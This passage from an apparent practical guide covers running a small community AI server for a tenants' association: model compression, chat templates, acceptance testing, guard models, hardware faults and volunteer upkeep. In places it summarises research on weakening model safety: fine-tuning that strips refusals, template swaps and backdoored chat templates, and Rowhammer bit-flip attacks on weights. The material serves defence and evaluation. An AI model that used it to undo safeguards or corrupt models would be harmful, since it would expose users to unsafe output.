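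Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with random errors of the same size. Averaged over several tries, the random errors barely changed refusals, so the particular pattern of rounding had caused the shift. Two 4-bit files of the same model can therefore behave differently. The Q4_K_M versions, a common choice on small servers, changed neither of the two models that had shifted. In Kadadekar's tests, Q4_K_M changed refusals by less than 3 points, as counted by the AI judge. The association could reasonably start with Q4_K_M or Q5_K_M, but it still has to test the particular file.

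Compression can also make very small models lose knowledge. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether compressed models could still define rare words that they used fluently. At Q4_K_M, every version with at least a billion parameters could still do so, except one that lost 5 per cent. The paper advises assuming that models under about 2 billion parameters lose such knowledge at stronger compression. A language group that wants translations would notice this loss sooner than a tenants' association would.

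### Templates, settings and conversation length

A chat model is trained on conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The chat template adds these markers to a member's message. With the wrong template, the model receives text unlike its safety training and may ramble or fail to refuse harmful requests. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) tested 7-billion-parameter models with each other's templates, to imitate an engineer who changes the model but forgets to change the template. Most of the models produced more harmful output.

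A chat template can also explain why an installed model falls short of its published score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that applying the model's own chat template lowered benchmark accuracy on all six models tested, so a score measured without one may overstate the performance members will get. The marking rule can have an even larger effect. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for picking the final answer out of a model's text, and the score on a mathematics test rose from 23 to 57 per cent.

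The inference server adds its own settings. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) explains that every Ollama model comes with a "modelfile", which can set the system prompt and the temperature, a number that controls how randomly the model picks each token. A packaged model may therefore arrive with instructions that someone else wrote. Servers can also handle the same weights differently. mySociety chose llama.cpp because Ollama didn't always recognise that less well-known models could use tools.

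The context window is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including the question, the documents and the answer. A steward may shorten it to save memory. For each token, the server stores two lists of numbers in every layer of the model. With 32 layers, 1,024 numbers in each list and 2 bytes per number, that comes to

2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token.

A conversation of 4,000 tokens then needs about half a gigabyte, and one of 32,000 tokens needs 4.2 gigabytes. If the steward sets the window to 2,000 tokens, a question that takes 4,000 with its leaflets and answer won't fit. Some programs silently drop the oldest text, which may include the system prompt or the leaflet with the right rule, and the model answers fluently from what is left. A steward can check for this by putting an invented fact at the start of a long conversation and asking for it at the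 end.

The model bases its answer on all the text it is given, including the system prompt and any documents. A leaflet can therefore override what the model learned in training, which may make the answer better or worse. An instruction to answer only from the leaflets may reduce invention but also make the model refuse a question it could have answered well. Testing the model without the documents and system prompt will not reveal these effects.

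### What retraining does to safety

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, often to teach it a group's style or language. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that it easily undoes safety training. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) recounts that as few as ten harmful examples could make attacks succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, while the model kept its general abilities. Harmless examples also weakened refusals, though less severely, so a well-meaning community could make its model less safe without intending to.

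*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes later studies. One team made a Llama 2 chat model less safe by training it on school mathematics. Another looked for the harmless examples that did the most damage and found that they tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. A training set made from tenancy leaflets would be full of lists, so it could also make a model less safe.

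*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises the likely reasons why further training can easily disturb safety training: safety training acts mainly on the first tokens of a reply and on a small part of the model's parameters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trains a model on harmless answers to harmless questions it at first refused, and examines when the model also becomes more willing to answer harmful requests. A clinic tired of refusals about ordinary medicines might well assemble such a training set without seeing the risk.

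*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) describes a partial remedy, which is to train the model without a safety prompt and add one only when people use it. With Llama 2, this reduced the harm in many cases while the model still improved at mathematics. Llama 2 is old, so the remedy needs testing again on any current model. Most groups should try a document store before retraining, since they can remove a bad leaflet from it in a minute. Retraining carries less risk when the model only sorts text for staff, as with the retrained Llama that helps mySociety flag immigration correspondence on its freedom-of-information site.

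### Checking the download

Before testing a model, a steward should make sure that the file is the intended one. The check takes perhaps an hour:

1. Download the file from the developer's own page, or from a named converter who says which original and which conversion program they used. Third parties make many of the 4-bit copies.
2. Choose a format that holds only data, such as GGUF or safetensors. Some older formats can run code when a program opens them.
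3. Compute the file's checksum, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the one on the publisher's page. A match shows that the file is the publisher's and arrived intact, but not that the publisher converted it well.
4. Read the chat template and compare it with the developer's. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that a GGUF file stores the template beside the weights, that inference servers load it automatically, and that anyone can change it with ordinary file-editing tools.
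5. Write down the exact version of the model and of the inference server, keep a spare copy of the file, and turn off automatic updates. A name such as "latest" may refer to a different file next month.

Even a correct file can be useless. *Saying, Not Knowing* reports that some 2-bit versions are released broken, with no warning, and recommends asking the model to define 100 common words or measuring how well it predicts a standard text. Kaya had to discard one compressed copy because its predictions had collapsed. These quick checks can detect a ruined model, but not one that has stopped refusing requests it should refuse.

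### Comparing the installed copy with the original

To learn whether compression made the model worse, the stewards need to compare it with the developer's 16-bit version. The 16-bit version won't fit on their card beside the compressed one, but they can rent a machine to run it. Running a 7-billion-parameter model on a private hosted server cost mySociety about $0.80 an hour. At ten seconds an answer, 300 questions take 50 minutes. The questions should contain no members' details, since the stewards will be sending them to a machine outside the building.

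Comparing the two sets of answers word for word doesn't help. Kaya's 8-bit copies predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, but at most 35 per cent of their replies matched the originals' token for token. The AI judge's verdict differed on 3 to 10 per cent of the prompts, in both directions, while the overall rate of harmful replies barely changed.

Comparing only total scores hides many of the answers that compression changes. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. Typically, about five times as many answers changed as the difference in score suggested, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. In 145 comparisons the scores were identical, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

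Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. It ignores every question on which the two copies are both right or both wrong. Let b be the number of questions that only the original gets right, and c the number that only the installed copy gets right. If the installed copy is no worse, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of b or more losses by luck is then

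p = [C(b+c, b) + C(b+c, b+1) + … + C(b+c, b+c)] ÷ 2^(b+c),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Suppose the association asks both copies 300 questions and they disagree on 18. If the original is right on 14 of these and the installed copy on 4, p is 0.015, and the stewards should look for a different file. If the split is 11 to 7, p is 0.24, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

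A p of 0.24 doesn't show that the copies are equally good, because a small test can miss a real difference. Singh gives a formula for the number of questions needed to confirm that two copies differ by less than a chosen margin. With the usual statistical settings and no true difference, it comes to

n = 6.18 × d ÷ m²,

where d is the share of questions on which the copies disagree and m is the margin. With 6 per cent disagreement and a margin of 2 points, the association would need about 930 questions. Its 300 are enough only for a margin of about 3.5 points.

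Sometimes the question is whether two services run the same model at all, for example when a group rents a backup. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from both services and count the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the services run the same model, answers from different services should agree with each other as often as answers from the same one. The test computes

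D = S(A,A) + S(B,B) − 2 × S(A,B),

where S is the average agreement within or between services A and B. D should be close to zero if the models are the same. To see how large D could become by luck, the tester shuffles the answers between the two services many times and recomputes it.

The test typically detected a changed model 77 per cent of the time, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted copies of Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Those services have probably changed since, but the method still works and costs less than a dollar per service.

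Newer tests need less data. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from single-token answers. Small models may be harder to tell apart. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple text classifier separated compressed from full copies of a 70-billion-parameter model almost perfectly, but did no better than chance with an 8-billion-parameter model.

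A 4-bit copy is expected to differ from its original, so failing an identity test doesn't show whether the copy is worse. The association also doesn't need this test to identify a file on its own disk, because a checksum does that for free.

### Building the acceptance test

The acceptance test checks whether the model is good enough for tenants, since even an exact copy will be unfit if the original was. The tester types each question into the ordinary chat page so that the test also covers the template, the documents and the filters.

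The best source of questions is the group's own record of enquiries, with names removed. Someone should draw from it at random, so that common questions come up often. For each question, a person who knows the subject writes the correct answer, its source and date, and what would count as a materially wrong reply. They should do this before seeing the system's answer, because it's easy to mark a fluent answer too generously.

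Speakers of each language should write the test questions for it. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) built a safety test from questions by 155 African experts, including health workers, lawyers and teachers. They used machine translation to extend it to other languages, but had to drop Tumbuka because the translations scored close to zero for quality. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) also found severe mistranslations behind some of its most extreme results. It tested 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages, and 22 were easier to mislead in English than in the less widely used languages. A group therefore can't guess which of its languages its model will be easiest to mislead in.

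The invented association might use 420 questions.

| Kind of question | Number | What counts as a pass | Failure rate that a perfect score can't exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions from the enquiry record, in English and Spanish | 300 | Agrees with the dated source | 1 per cent |
| Urgent questions about eviction, court dates and appeals | 60 | The system holds the answer for the adviser | 5 per cent |
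| Requests outside the permitted uses, such as doses of medicine, and plainly harmful ones | 30 | Declines and says where to get help | 10 per cent |
| Harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill mould | 30 | Answers normally | 10 per cent |

The alarming but harmless questions show whether a model refuses too much, as the compressed Llama in Kaya's study did. Without them, a system that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

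People should mark the answers. Kaya's AI judge found harm in 21 per cent of one model's replies, while human labellers found it in 38 per cent, mostly because the judge passed replies that had begun to comply when the length limit cut them off. At two minutes per answer, marking 420 answers takes 14 hours, nearly two weeks of the stewards' combined time, so the association should ask other members to help. It could run the whole test for a new model and a fixed sample of perhaps 60 questions after a small change. It should keep some of the questions hidden from the person who adjusts the system prompt, so that the system isn't gradually tuned to the test.

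### What 300 answers can show

Suppose the system answers all 300 ordinary questions correctly. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the answers are independent, the chance of no failure in n questions is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n. The last column of the table above uses this approximation, known as the rule of three. With n = 300, it gives 1 per cent. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a perfect score would happen less than one time in twenty. At 100 questions a day, a model with a perfect score could still have a 1 per cent failure rate and give about 30 bad answers a month.

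With three failures in 300, the measured rate is 1 per cent, but the upper bound rises to 2.6 per cent, the failure rate at which three or fewer failures would happen 5 per cent of the time. The association would have to allow for two or three bad answers a day.

The safety case reported that 2 per cent of answers were materially wrong. If that was six answers in 300, the upper bound is 3.9 per cent, just below the 4 per cent at which the case would be withdrawn. At that rate there would be 117 wrong answers a month instead of 60. The figure for urgent questions is much less certain. In the trial, the system held back 19 of 20, so it missed 5 per cent, but with so few questions the true share could be as high as 22 per cent. Answers to about 43 of the 200 urgent questions a month might then reach members unchecked, instead of ten. The table therefore has 60 urgent questions rather than 20.

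These bounds hold only if the test questions resemble the ones members ask. Members misspell words, mix languages and ask follow-up questions that make no sense alone. If a fifth of their questions are of kinds the test left out, and the system gets 10 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest wrong, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per cent, nearly three times the bound.

Questions that repeat one another also weaken the result. If the 300 questions are ten rewordings of each of 30 topics, and the system gets all ten right or all ten wrong on each topic, the test is only as strong as one with 30 questions, and the bound is 10 per cent. Drawing new questions from the enquiry record for each full test helps with both problems, as does repeated testing in service.

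### What a guard model adds and misses

A guard model gives the association a second chance to stop a harmful request or answer when the main model fails to refuse. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who do not sell such systems, compared 33 of them in *BELLS-O*. Among specialised guards, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, did best. It caught 94.9 per cent of harmful requests and 95.8 per cent of harmful answers, taking less than a fifth of a second for each on a data-centre card.

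The guard flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, but by the rule of three, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. If 30 of the association's 3,000 monthly questions were harmful, the guard would catch 28 or 29 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would also flag about 30 harmless questions, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline cases, which are common in housing advice because a tenant who describes a violent neighbour uses violent words. Other tests look less favourable. In *Exstill* (2026), the smaller Qwen3Guard models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged between 17.8 and 29.2 per cent of one set of prompts, while the developer's own guard flagged 9.8 per cent, which the paper presents as an advantage. The comparison comes from a rival developer, but the gap between the tests shows how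 much a false-alarm rate depends on the prompts.

The guard has to share the card with the main model. If the main model takes 4.7 gigabytes and conversations take another 2, about 9 of the association's 16 remain. The table shows estimates of what would fit, based on the parameter counts in *TRACE* (2026). The 16-bit estimates assume 2 gigabytes per billion parameters, and the 4-bit estimates use the ratio of file size to parameter count in the compressed 8-billion-parameter model.

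| Guard model | Parameters | Gigabytes at 16 bits | Gigabytes at 4 bits | Fits in 9 gigabytes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, small | 0.6 billion | 1.2 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Qwen3Guard, medium | 4 billion | 8 | 2.4 | Yes, but barely at 16 bits |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 8 billion | 16 | 4.7 | Only at 4 bits |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 24 | 7.1 | Only at 4 bits |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 40 | 12 | No |

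Compressing a guard also changes it, so its published error rates may no longer apply. The smaller versions at full precision are therefore attractive, and they seem to perform almost as well as the larger ones. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) lists the Qwen developers' own results as F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of harmful text a guard finds with the share of its flags that are right. The medium and large versions both average 83.6, and the small one averages 81.3.

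Language matters more than size. Abdullahi and colleagues asked guard models whether an assistant had broken a set of local rules. The large Qwen3Guard scored 64 in English and 42 when both the conversation and the rules were in an African language. It may have scored low partly because it was built around fixed categories of harm. But gpt-oss-safeguard, which is meant to follow user-supplied rules, also fell, from 97 to 78. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard, did about equally badly in both, at 58 and 61.

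Specialized jailbreak detectors are a poor choice for the association. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl and colleagues found that every one of them flagged more than a quarter of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. The researchers didn't test conversations in which someone works towards a harmful request over several turns, so we don't know how well the guards handle them.

A guard of this kind would not have detected the wrong notice period, because it screens for harmful content, and a polite, confident answer that gives a tenant 14 days instead of 28 doesn't contain any. The stewards shouldn't count the guard as a control on the 60 wrong answers a month, since it removes none of them. They should still run all 420 test questions through it, because a guard that blocks questions about mould or eviction can make a good model useless to the people who need it.

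## Keeping the hardware and the service running

An acceptance test shows how the system answered on one day. Tenants can rely on that result only while the server keeps running and computes as it did during the test. In the hypothetical tenants' association, both conditions depend on one machine in an office and two volunteers who are usually off site.

### How a small server fails

Most failures are obvious once somebody tries to use the service, and the symptom usually points to the cause.

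| What fails | What people notice | What a steward can try first |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Everything stops at once, and the server may stay off when the electricity returns | Set the machine to start by itself after a power cut |
| Cooling | Answers slow down on warm afternoons, then the machine shuts off | Clean the fans and move the machine out of its cupboard |
| Disk | The model loads slowly, or new conversations don't save | Free some space, or replace the disk and restore a backup |
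| Network | The chat page works in the office but not from home | Restart the router, then check the web address and its certificate |
| Graphics memory is full | Short questions work, but long ones fail or crawl | Limit the length and number of conversations |
| An update | The service stops straight after a restart | Go back to the previous version |
| A flipped bit in memory | Nothing, or odd answers from a server that looks healthy | Restart, which loads the model afresh from disk |

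A certificate is a file that proves to a browser that it has reached the right site. It expires within a few months unless renewed, and browsers then warn members away from the site even though the server still works.

Power cuts, disk failures and botched upgrades can corrupt the database behind a chat page. The documentation for Mastodon, software that anyone can use to run a small social network, warns of the same risk to its database. A small battery unit would give the server a few minutes to shut down properly if the power fails.

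The card's heat depends on how hard it works. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports that an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, draws 350 to 450 watts under sustained load. That is about as much as a small heater. If each of the association's 100 daily answers took ten seconds, its card would work for only about 17 minutes a day, so overheating is most likely during a long acceptance test or when a member's script runs all night.

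Graphics memory can fill up without any fault in the hardware. On the association's 16-gigabyte card, the model takes 4.7 gigabytes and a medium-sized guard model takes 2.4. Two 32,000-token conversations together add 8.4, for a total of 15.5, so a third long conversation won't fit. Some inference servers reject it, while others move part of the model to the main processor, which slows everyone's answers.

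### How often graphics cards fail

The best measurements come from data centres. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 855 days of error logs from Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 graphics processors. A single defective card produced more than half of the 63,253 errors counted.

The table converts four of the other counts into an average interval for one card, assuming that all 848 cards of the generation examined most closely ran for the whole period.

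| Error | Count | Average interval for one card |
|---|---|---|
| The card's management chip stops responding | 2,136 | 11 months |
| The card loses contact with its power-management unit | 128 | 16 years |
| Two bits flip together in memory | 32 | 62 years |
| The computer can no longer reach the card | 31 | 64 years |

The errors were spread unevenly across the cards, which the averages don't show. Only about six of the 848 cards had double flips, mostly while staff were still testing the machine. Cui and colleagues conclude that an early stress test is worthwhile because it finds defective cards. A group that buys a second-hand card should therefore run it hard for a few days before members depend on it. Someone also has to check the results, since one of Delta's cards repeated the same memory error for 17 days in May 2022 before anybody reset it.

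These figures apply only roughly to a single card in a community hall. A hall is dustier and warmer than a data centre, but the association's card would be busy about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to 51 per cent for Delta's. Delta's staff linked failures of the management chip to demanding workloads, so a lightly used card may have fewer of them. Rates also differ between generations of hardware, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that memory errors are 3.2 times as frequent on NVIDIA's H100 as on the older A100. A steward could reasonably plan for the card to hang and need a restart about once a year, and keep enough money to replace it once.

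Other failures may be a bigger worry than the graphics card. Delta had eight system-wide outages during the study, and Cui and colleagues traced none of them to a graphics processor. Networks caused three, file systems two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused the other. A server in an office also depends on a network, a file system, maintenance and a power supply, but it doesn't have Delta's repair staff.

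### Errors that change answers without a crash

A computer stores a model as ones and zeros, and occasionally one flips by accident. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes. The answer stays the same, the program crashes, or the model produces different text without warning, which is called silent data corruption. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026), which simulated flips in models' weights, reports that these can cause incoherent text, gradual drift in meaning, and answers that break off.

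Error-correcting memory (ECC) catches most such flips by storing a few extra bits calculated from the data. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes workstation cards that appear to store one extra byte for every 16. When the card reads the data, it repeats the calculation and compares the result with the stored bits. If one bit has flipped, the mismatch shows which one, and the card flips it back. If two have flipped, the card detects the error but can't locate it, so it stops. Three flips can produce the same mismatch as a single flip elsewhere, so the card may flip the wrong bit.

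Many consumer cards have no ECC, probably because gamers wouldn't pay for it. In a game, a flipped bit usually means one wrong pixel for a fraction of a second, while ECC takes up memory and slows the card down. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, tested NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation card whose ECC is off by default. Turning it on used about 6.5 per cent of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 per cent. The same share of a 16-gigabyte card's memory would be about one gigabyte, which is worth giving up if the card offers the choice. The newer RTX 5090, a consumer card, corrects single flips inside its memory chips.

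The *GPUHammer* experiments also show that one flipped bit can ruin a model's accuracy. The researchers tested five image-recognition models using a technique called Rowhammer, which reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits there. In the worst case, a single flip cut accuracy from 80 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. Other single flips changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

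The difference lies in which bit flips. A 16-bit weight consists of a sign bit s, a five-bit exponent e and a ten-bit fraction m, and for ordinary values it equals

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m ÷ 1,024).

The top bit of the exponent is worth 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and swamps everything added to it. A flip in the lowest bit of the fraction changes the weight by at most 0.1 per cent. In a 4-bit copy, a flip can only change a weight to another of its 16 possible values. But the file also contains 16-bit scale factors, and a bad flip in one of those would distort the whole block of weights it applies to.

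These flips were deliberate and in image models, so they don't show how often random flips would damage a language model. The attackers also had to run their own program on the card, which the association's members can't do through a chat page. The team found no flips on the one RTX 3080 it tested. ECC no longer fully protects against a deliberate attack. With ECC on, the *GPUThor* attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour and sometimes corrupted data without a crash.

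Published failure rates are little help in estimating how often bits flip by chance on consumer cards. Delta's logs omit single flips because ECC repairs them, but a card without ECC would leave them in place. Even for data-centre cards, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes the error patterns as underexplored. Such errors are probably much rarer than the association's 60 ordinary wrong answers a month, but a flip in a stored weight can affect every answer until someone restarts the server.

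A steward can lower the risk of silent errors by leaving the graphics card at its factory settings. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists aggressive voltage and clock settings among the causes, along with ageing and hidden defects. Hobbyists often change these settings to get more speed or less noise. A weekly restart also helps because it replaces the contents of graphics memory with a fresh copy from the disk.

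To check for silent errors, a steward can save the model's answers to ten fixed questions and ask the same questions again later, with the temperature at zero each time so that the model always picks the most likely token. With the same model file, software and graphics card, and nobody else using the server, the answers should normally match word for word. If they differ but match again after a restart, a flipped bit is a likely cause. If they still differ after a restart, the steward should suspect an update, a changed file or a failing card.

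### What 99 per cent means

Availability depends on how often a part fails and on how long it stays broken. If it runs for U days between failures and then takes R days to repair,

availability = U ÷ (U + R).

A server that fails every 90 days and is down for three days until a volunteer restarts it has an availability of 96.8 per cent. If someone can restart it within two hours, the same hardware has an availability of 99.9 per cent. For a small group, a way to restart the server from home is likely to help more than a better server.

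An availability of 99 per cent sounds high but allows 3.65 days of downtime a year. The service also needs several parts to work at once. If the power, the network, the server and the chat software are each available 99 per cent of the time, and fail independently, the service is available for

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.961,

or about 96 per cent of the time. It is down for 14 days a year, even though no single part is down for more than four.

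Stewards, by contrast, can cover for one another, so adding more of them reduces the time when nobody is reachable. If each of the two is reachable 70 per cent of the time, and their absences are independent, both are unreachable for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time, or 33 days a year. A third steward would reduce that to 2.7 per cent, or ten days.

Absences are rarely independent. Suppose the two stewards are each unreachable for 30 per cent of the year, including a fortnight's holiday they take at the same time. Nobody is reachable for those 14 days, and chance overlaps in the rest of the year add about 26. The total is 40 days, compared with 33 if their absences were independent. If all their absences coincided, it would be 110. Failures can also coincide with absences, since an August heatwave may stop the server while both stewards are on holiday.

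### How long volunteer-run services stay up

There is little direct evidence on the uptime of community AI servers, but researchers have measured the uptime of Mastodon servers, many of them run by volunteers in their spare time. In *Challenges in the Decentralised Web*, Raman, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) used records from a monitoring service that tried to reach each of 4,328 servers every five minutes from April 2017 to July 2018.

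The Mastodon servers were down 10.95 per cent of the time on average, equal to 40 days a year. Twitter, which was notorious for breaking down in 2007, was down 1.25 per cent of the time that year. About half of the Mastodon servers were down less than 5 per cent of the time, while 11 per cent were unreachable more than half the time. Small servers had the most downtime, with a median of 12 per cent. A quarter of all servers had at least one outage that lasted a day or longer.

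Raman and colleagues couldn't establish the cause of most outages, but expired certificates accounted for 6.3 per cent of them. On 23 July 2018, 105 servers were down because their certificates, all from the same free issuer, had expired together. Automatic renewal and a calendar reminder would prevent most such failures.

The outage figures leave out servers that never returned. Over the 15 months, 21.3 per cent of all the servers disappeared for good, which is roughly one in six a year. Many of these were probably experiments that nobody depended on, so a tenants' association with a budget and a committee should do better. But many Mastodon servers ran on machines rented from hosting companies, which look after the power and the disks. An association with a server in its own office has more to repair. The figures are also eight years old, and the software may have improved since then.

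Community servers often close because the one person running them is exhausted. The server mastodon.technology closed in 2022 after more than six years under a single administrator, Ash Furrow. In a statement quoted in Changelog's *Mastodon.technology is shutting down*, Furrow described caring for a terminally ill relative while trouble at Twitter sent new users to the server, and waking up to alerts that it was down. The server had also become too complex for one person to run. Furrow (2022), in *Dear mastodon.technology community*, explained that a new administrator would have had access to years of private data, so vetting one would have taken a lot of work, though it might have been possible six months earlier.

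Renting the machine doesn't remove this risk. According to the *federated press shutdown notice* (2026), the company hosting federated.press, a small server for journalists, permanently lost its members' pictures and videos. The administrator had run the server for four years, paying most of the costs himself with help from two regular donors. He had no time or money left to move it, so he announced that it would close on 30 June 2026.

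As a service grows, the number of volunteers may not keep up with the work. *Will Admins Cope?* (2023) examined 1,740 servers on Mastodon and similar networks and found that the number of administrators doesn't rise in proportion to the number of posts. The study concerned moderation rather than repairs, but a tenants' association with two stewards will probably still have only two when its members start asking 500 questions a day.

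Community broadband networks are another comparison. *Towards Decentralised Resilient Community Cloud Infrastructures* (2017) describes the equipment of guifi.net, a large member-built network in Catalonia, as "highly unreliable", although the points that link whole districts stay reachable more of the time, perhaps partly because many people notice when a central link fails. *nodewatcher* (2016), about software for monitoring such networks, says that volunteers want to see whether anyone uses the equipment they maintain. A monthly note telling the stewards how many tenants the system helped costs nothing and might persuade one of them to stay another year.

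### When members pool their machines

A pool of members' computers seems to avoid dependence on one server. Whether it does depends on how the software divides the work.

SwarmLLM splits a model's layers among several devices and gives more layers to the more capable ones. For each token, the devices run their layers in sequence, each passing its results to the next, and the last one chooses the token. All the devices have to stay connected throughout, so losing any one of them stops the chain. If six devices each have a 95 per cent chance of staying connected for an hour, the chance that all six do is 0.95^6, or 74 per cent.

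When a laptop leaves the network, the group loses the model layers it was running and the intermediate results it had stored for the conversation. The remaining devices have to load those layers and process the conversation again before they can continue. If they don't have enough memory to do this, the model stops running.

Exchanges such as co/core send a whole job to one machine. If that machine leaves, only that job fails, and the software can send it elsewhere. But Graze says that only one exchange is running, so a fault there could stop the service for everyone. The founder of Evolving Edge, a commercial network, told IEEE Spectrum that it could lose 100 of 250,000 machines without any effect. A pool of six machines would lose a sixth of its capacity if one left. Tom's Hardware treats commercial networks' claims about cost and speed as unproven until they operate at scale.

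Pooling hardware also means trusting other people's computers. Block's *buzz sharing compute powered by meshllm* warns that a machine's owner can see the prompts sent to it, and that users have to trust the results. A faulty card or a dishonest owner could return wrong text that looks normal.

Repeating the work can expose this. The software gives the same job to two machines and compares the answers, and if they differ, a third machine decides. Checking every job doubles the computing, so a pool might check one in ten. Suppose a faulty machine spoils 5 per cent of its jobs. The chance of catching it on any one job is then 0.1 × 0.05, or half of 1 per cent. After n jobs, the chance of having caught it at least once is

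1 − 0.995^n,

which is 39 per cent after 100 jobs and 92 per cent after 500. Spot checks will find a bad machine eventually, but it may have given about 25 wrong answers by then.

Two machines can run the same model correctly and still produce different text, because different graphics cards round numbers slightly differently. Like compression, this can tip a close choice between two tokens. A fair check therefore gives both machines the same text and compares the probabilities they calculate, allowing for small differences. If the model is split across devices, a second device can repeat one device's layers on the same input and compare the resulting numbers. Both checks send the material to another member's computer.

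Checking only doubtful answers takes less computing. Conffab's *What If You Never Needed an API Key Again?* summarises a talk about a pooled system that detects when the model is unsure of its next token, then sends the text to other machines to verify. This would miss a wrong answer if the model was confident in it. Repeating the question on the same model will not catch the model's own mistakes either. If the model wrongly gives the notice period as 14 days, all six laptops will give the same answer.

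Field Station's session on 15 September 2026 was supposed to provide some practical evidence. Belshaw and Watson promised to publish an account of what worked, what broke and what caused friction, but none seems to have appeared.

### Backups, handover and closure

In its Server Covenant, the Mastodon project asks administrators for daily backups, a second person with emergency access, and three months' warning before closure. A community AI server needs all three, as well as some funding.

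A backup should contain everything the stewards couldn't download again: the leaflets, the settings, the system prompt, the list of accounts and the acceptance test. It should also contain the spare copy of the model file. The stewards should decide separately whether to back up conversations, since each copy is another place from which they can leak. Many groups will do better not to back them up. Pirate Party Belgium says its Mastodon server makes an encrypted backup of the database every night and stores it in at least two other places, which is realistic for a small volunteer body. The association could copy its files to a disk at the chair's home and another at the adviser's office.

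A backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete, or encrypted with a key that was stored only on the dead server. *Mastodon Backups & Data Independence*, from a hosting company, compares a practice restore to a fire drill. Twice a year, a steward can rebuild the system on a borrowed computer using only the backup, time the job, and ask the model a few of the test questions. If the rebuild takes a weekend, the association can expect a dead disk to keep the system offline for about that long.

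Members need a fallback for that weekend. A spare power supply and disk are cheap and shorten the outage, and a hosted model can take over harmless jobs such as routine translation. If the association's server is available 96 per cent of the time and the hosted one 99 per cent, both are down together for 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.04 per cent of the time, or three and a half hours a year. This holds only if members can reach the hosted model without going through the association's chat page, which may also be down. For evictions and court dates, the fallback should be the adviser's phone number, on paper and on the noticeboard.

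The stewards should write the handover document while both are still keen. It should list where the machine is, how to restart it, which versions it runs, who gets the bills, and when the web address and certificate expire. The best test is to ask a member who has never touched the server to restart it using the document. If Furrow had started looking for a successor before the crisis, the server might have survived.

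Both stewards need access to the passwords, or the second won't be able to follow the instructions. A shared password manager works for daily use. For emergencies, the chair can keep the administrator password and the backup key in a sealed envelope, and two officers can sign when they open it. When a steward leaves, the remaining steward should change every password the same week.

The association should also save for the next machine. Spread over five years, a new machine costs 116 dollars a month, or 29 cents per member. *Community Networks and Sustainability* (2017) describes how guifi.net shares network costs among the participants who use the network. An association can do the same through its dues, which are steadier than relying on one person's willingness to pay.

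Even a well-run service may have to close, and the association should decide how before it opens. *The why and how of backing up your Mastodon data* notes that some servers have vanished without warning even though their administrators had signed Mastodon's server covenant. An association can guard against this by keeping three months' running costs in reserve from the start. Fedi.Tips' *Closing your Fediverse server gracefully* advises setting a definite date, because a date prompts people to act, and announcing it on the server and by email. The stewards can then stop accepting new accounts, let members download what they want to keep, and tell them where to send questions. After the closing date, they should erase the disks and every backup, cancel any access keys, and keep paying for the web address for another year or so. Otherwise a stranger could register it and put up a chat page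 that looks like the old one.

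## Securing the server and limiting what agents may do

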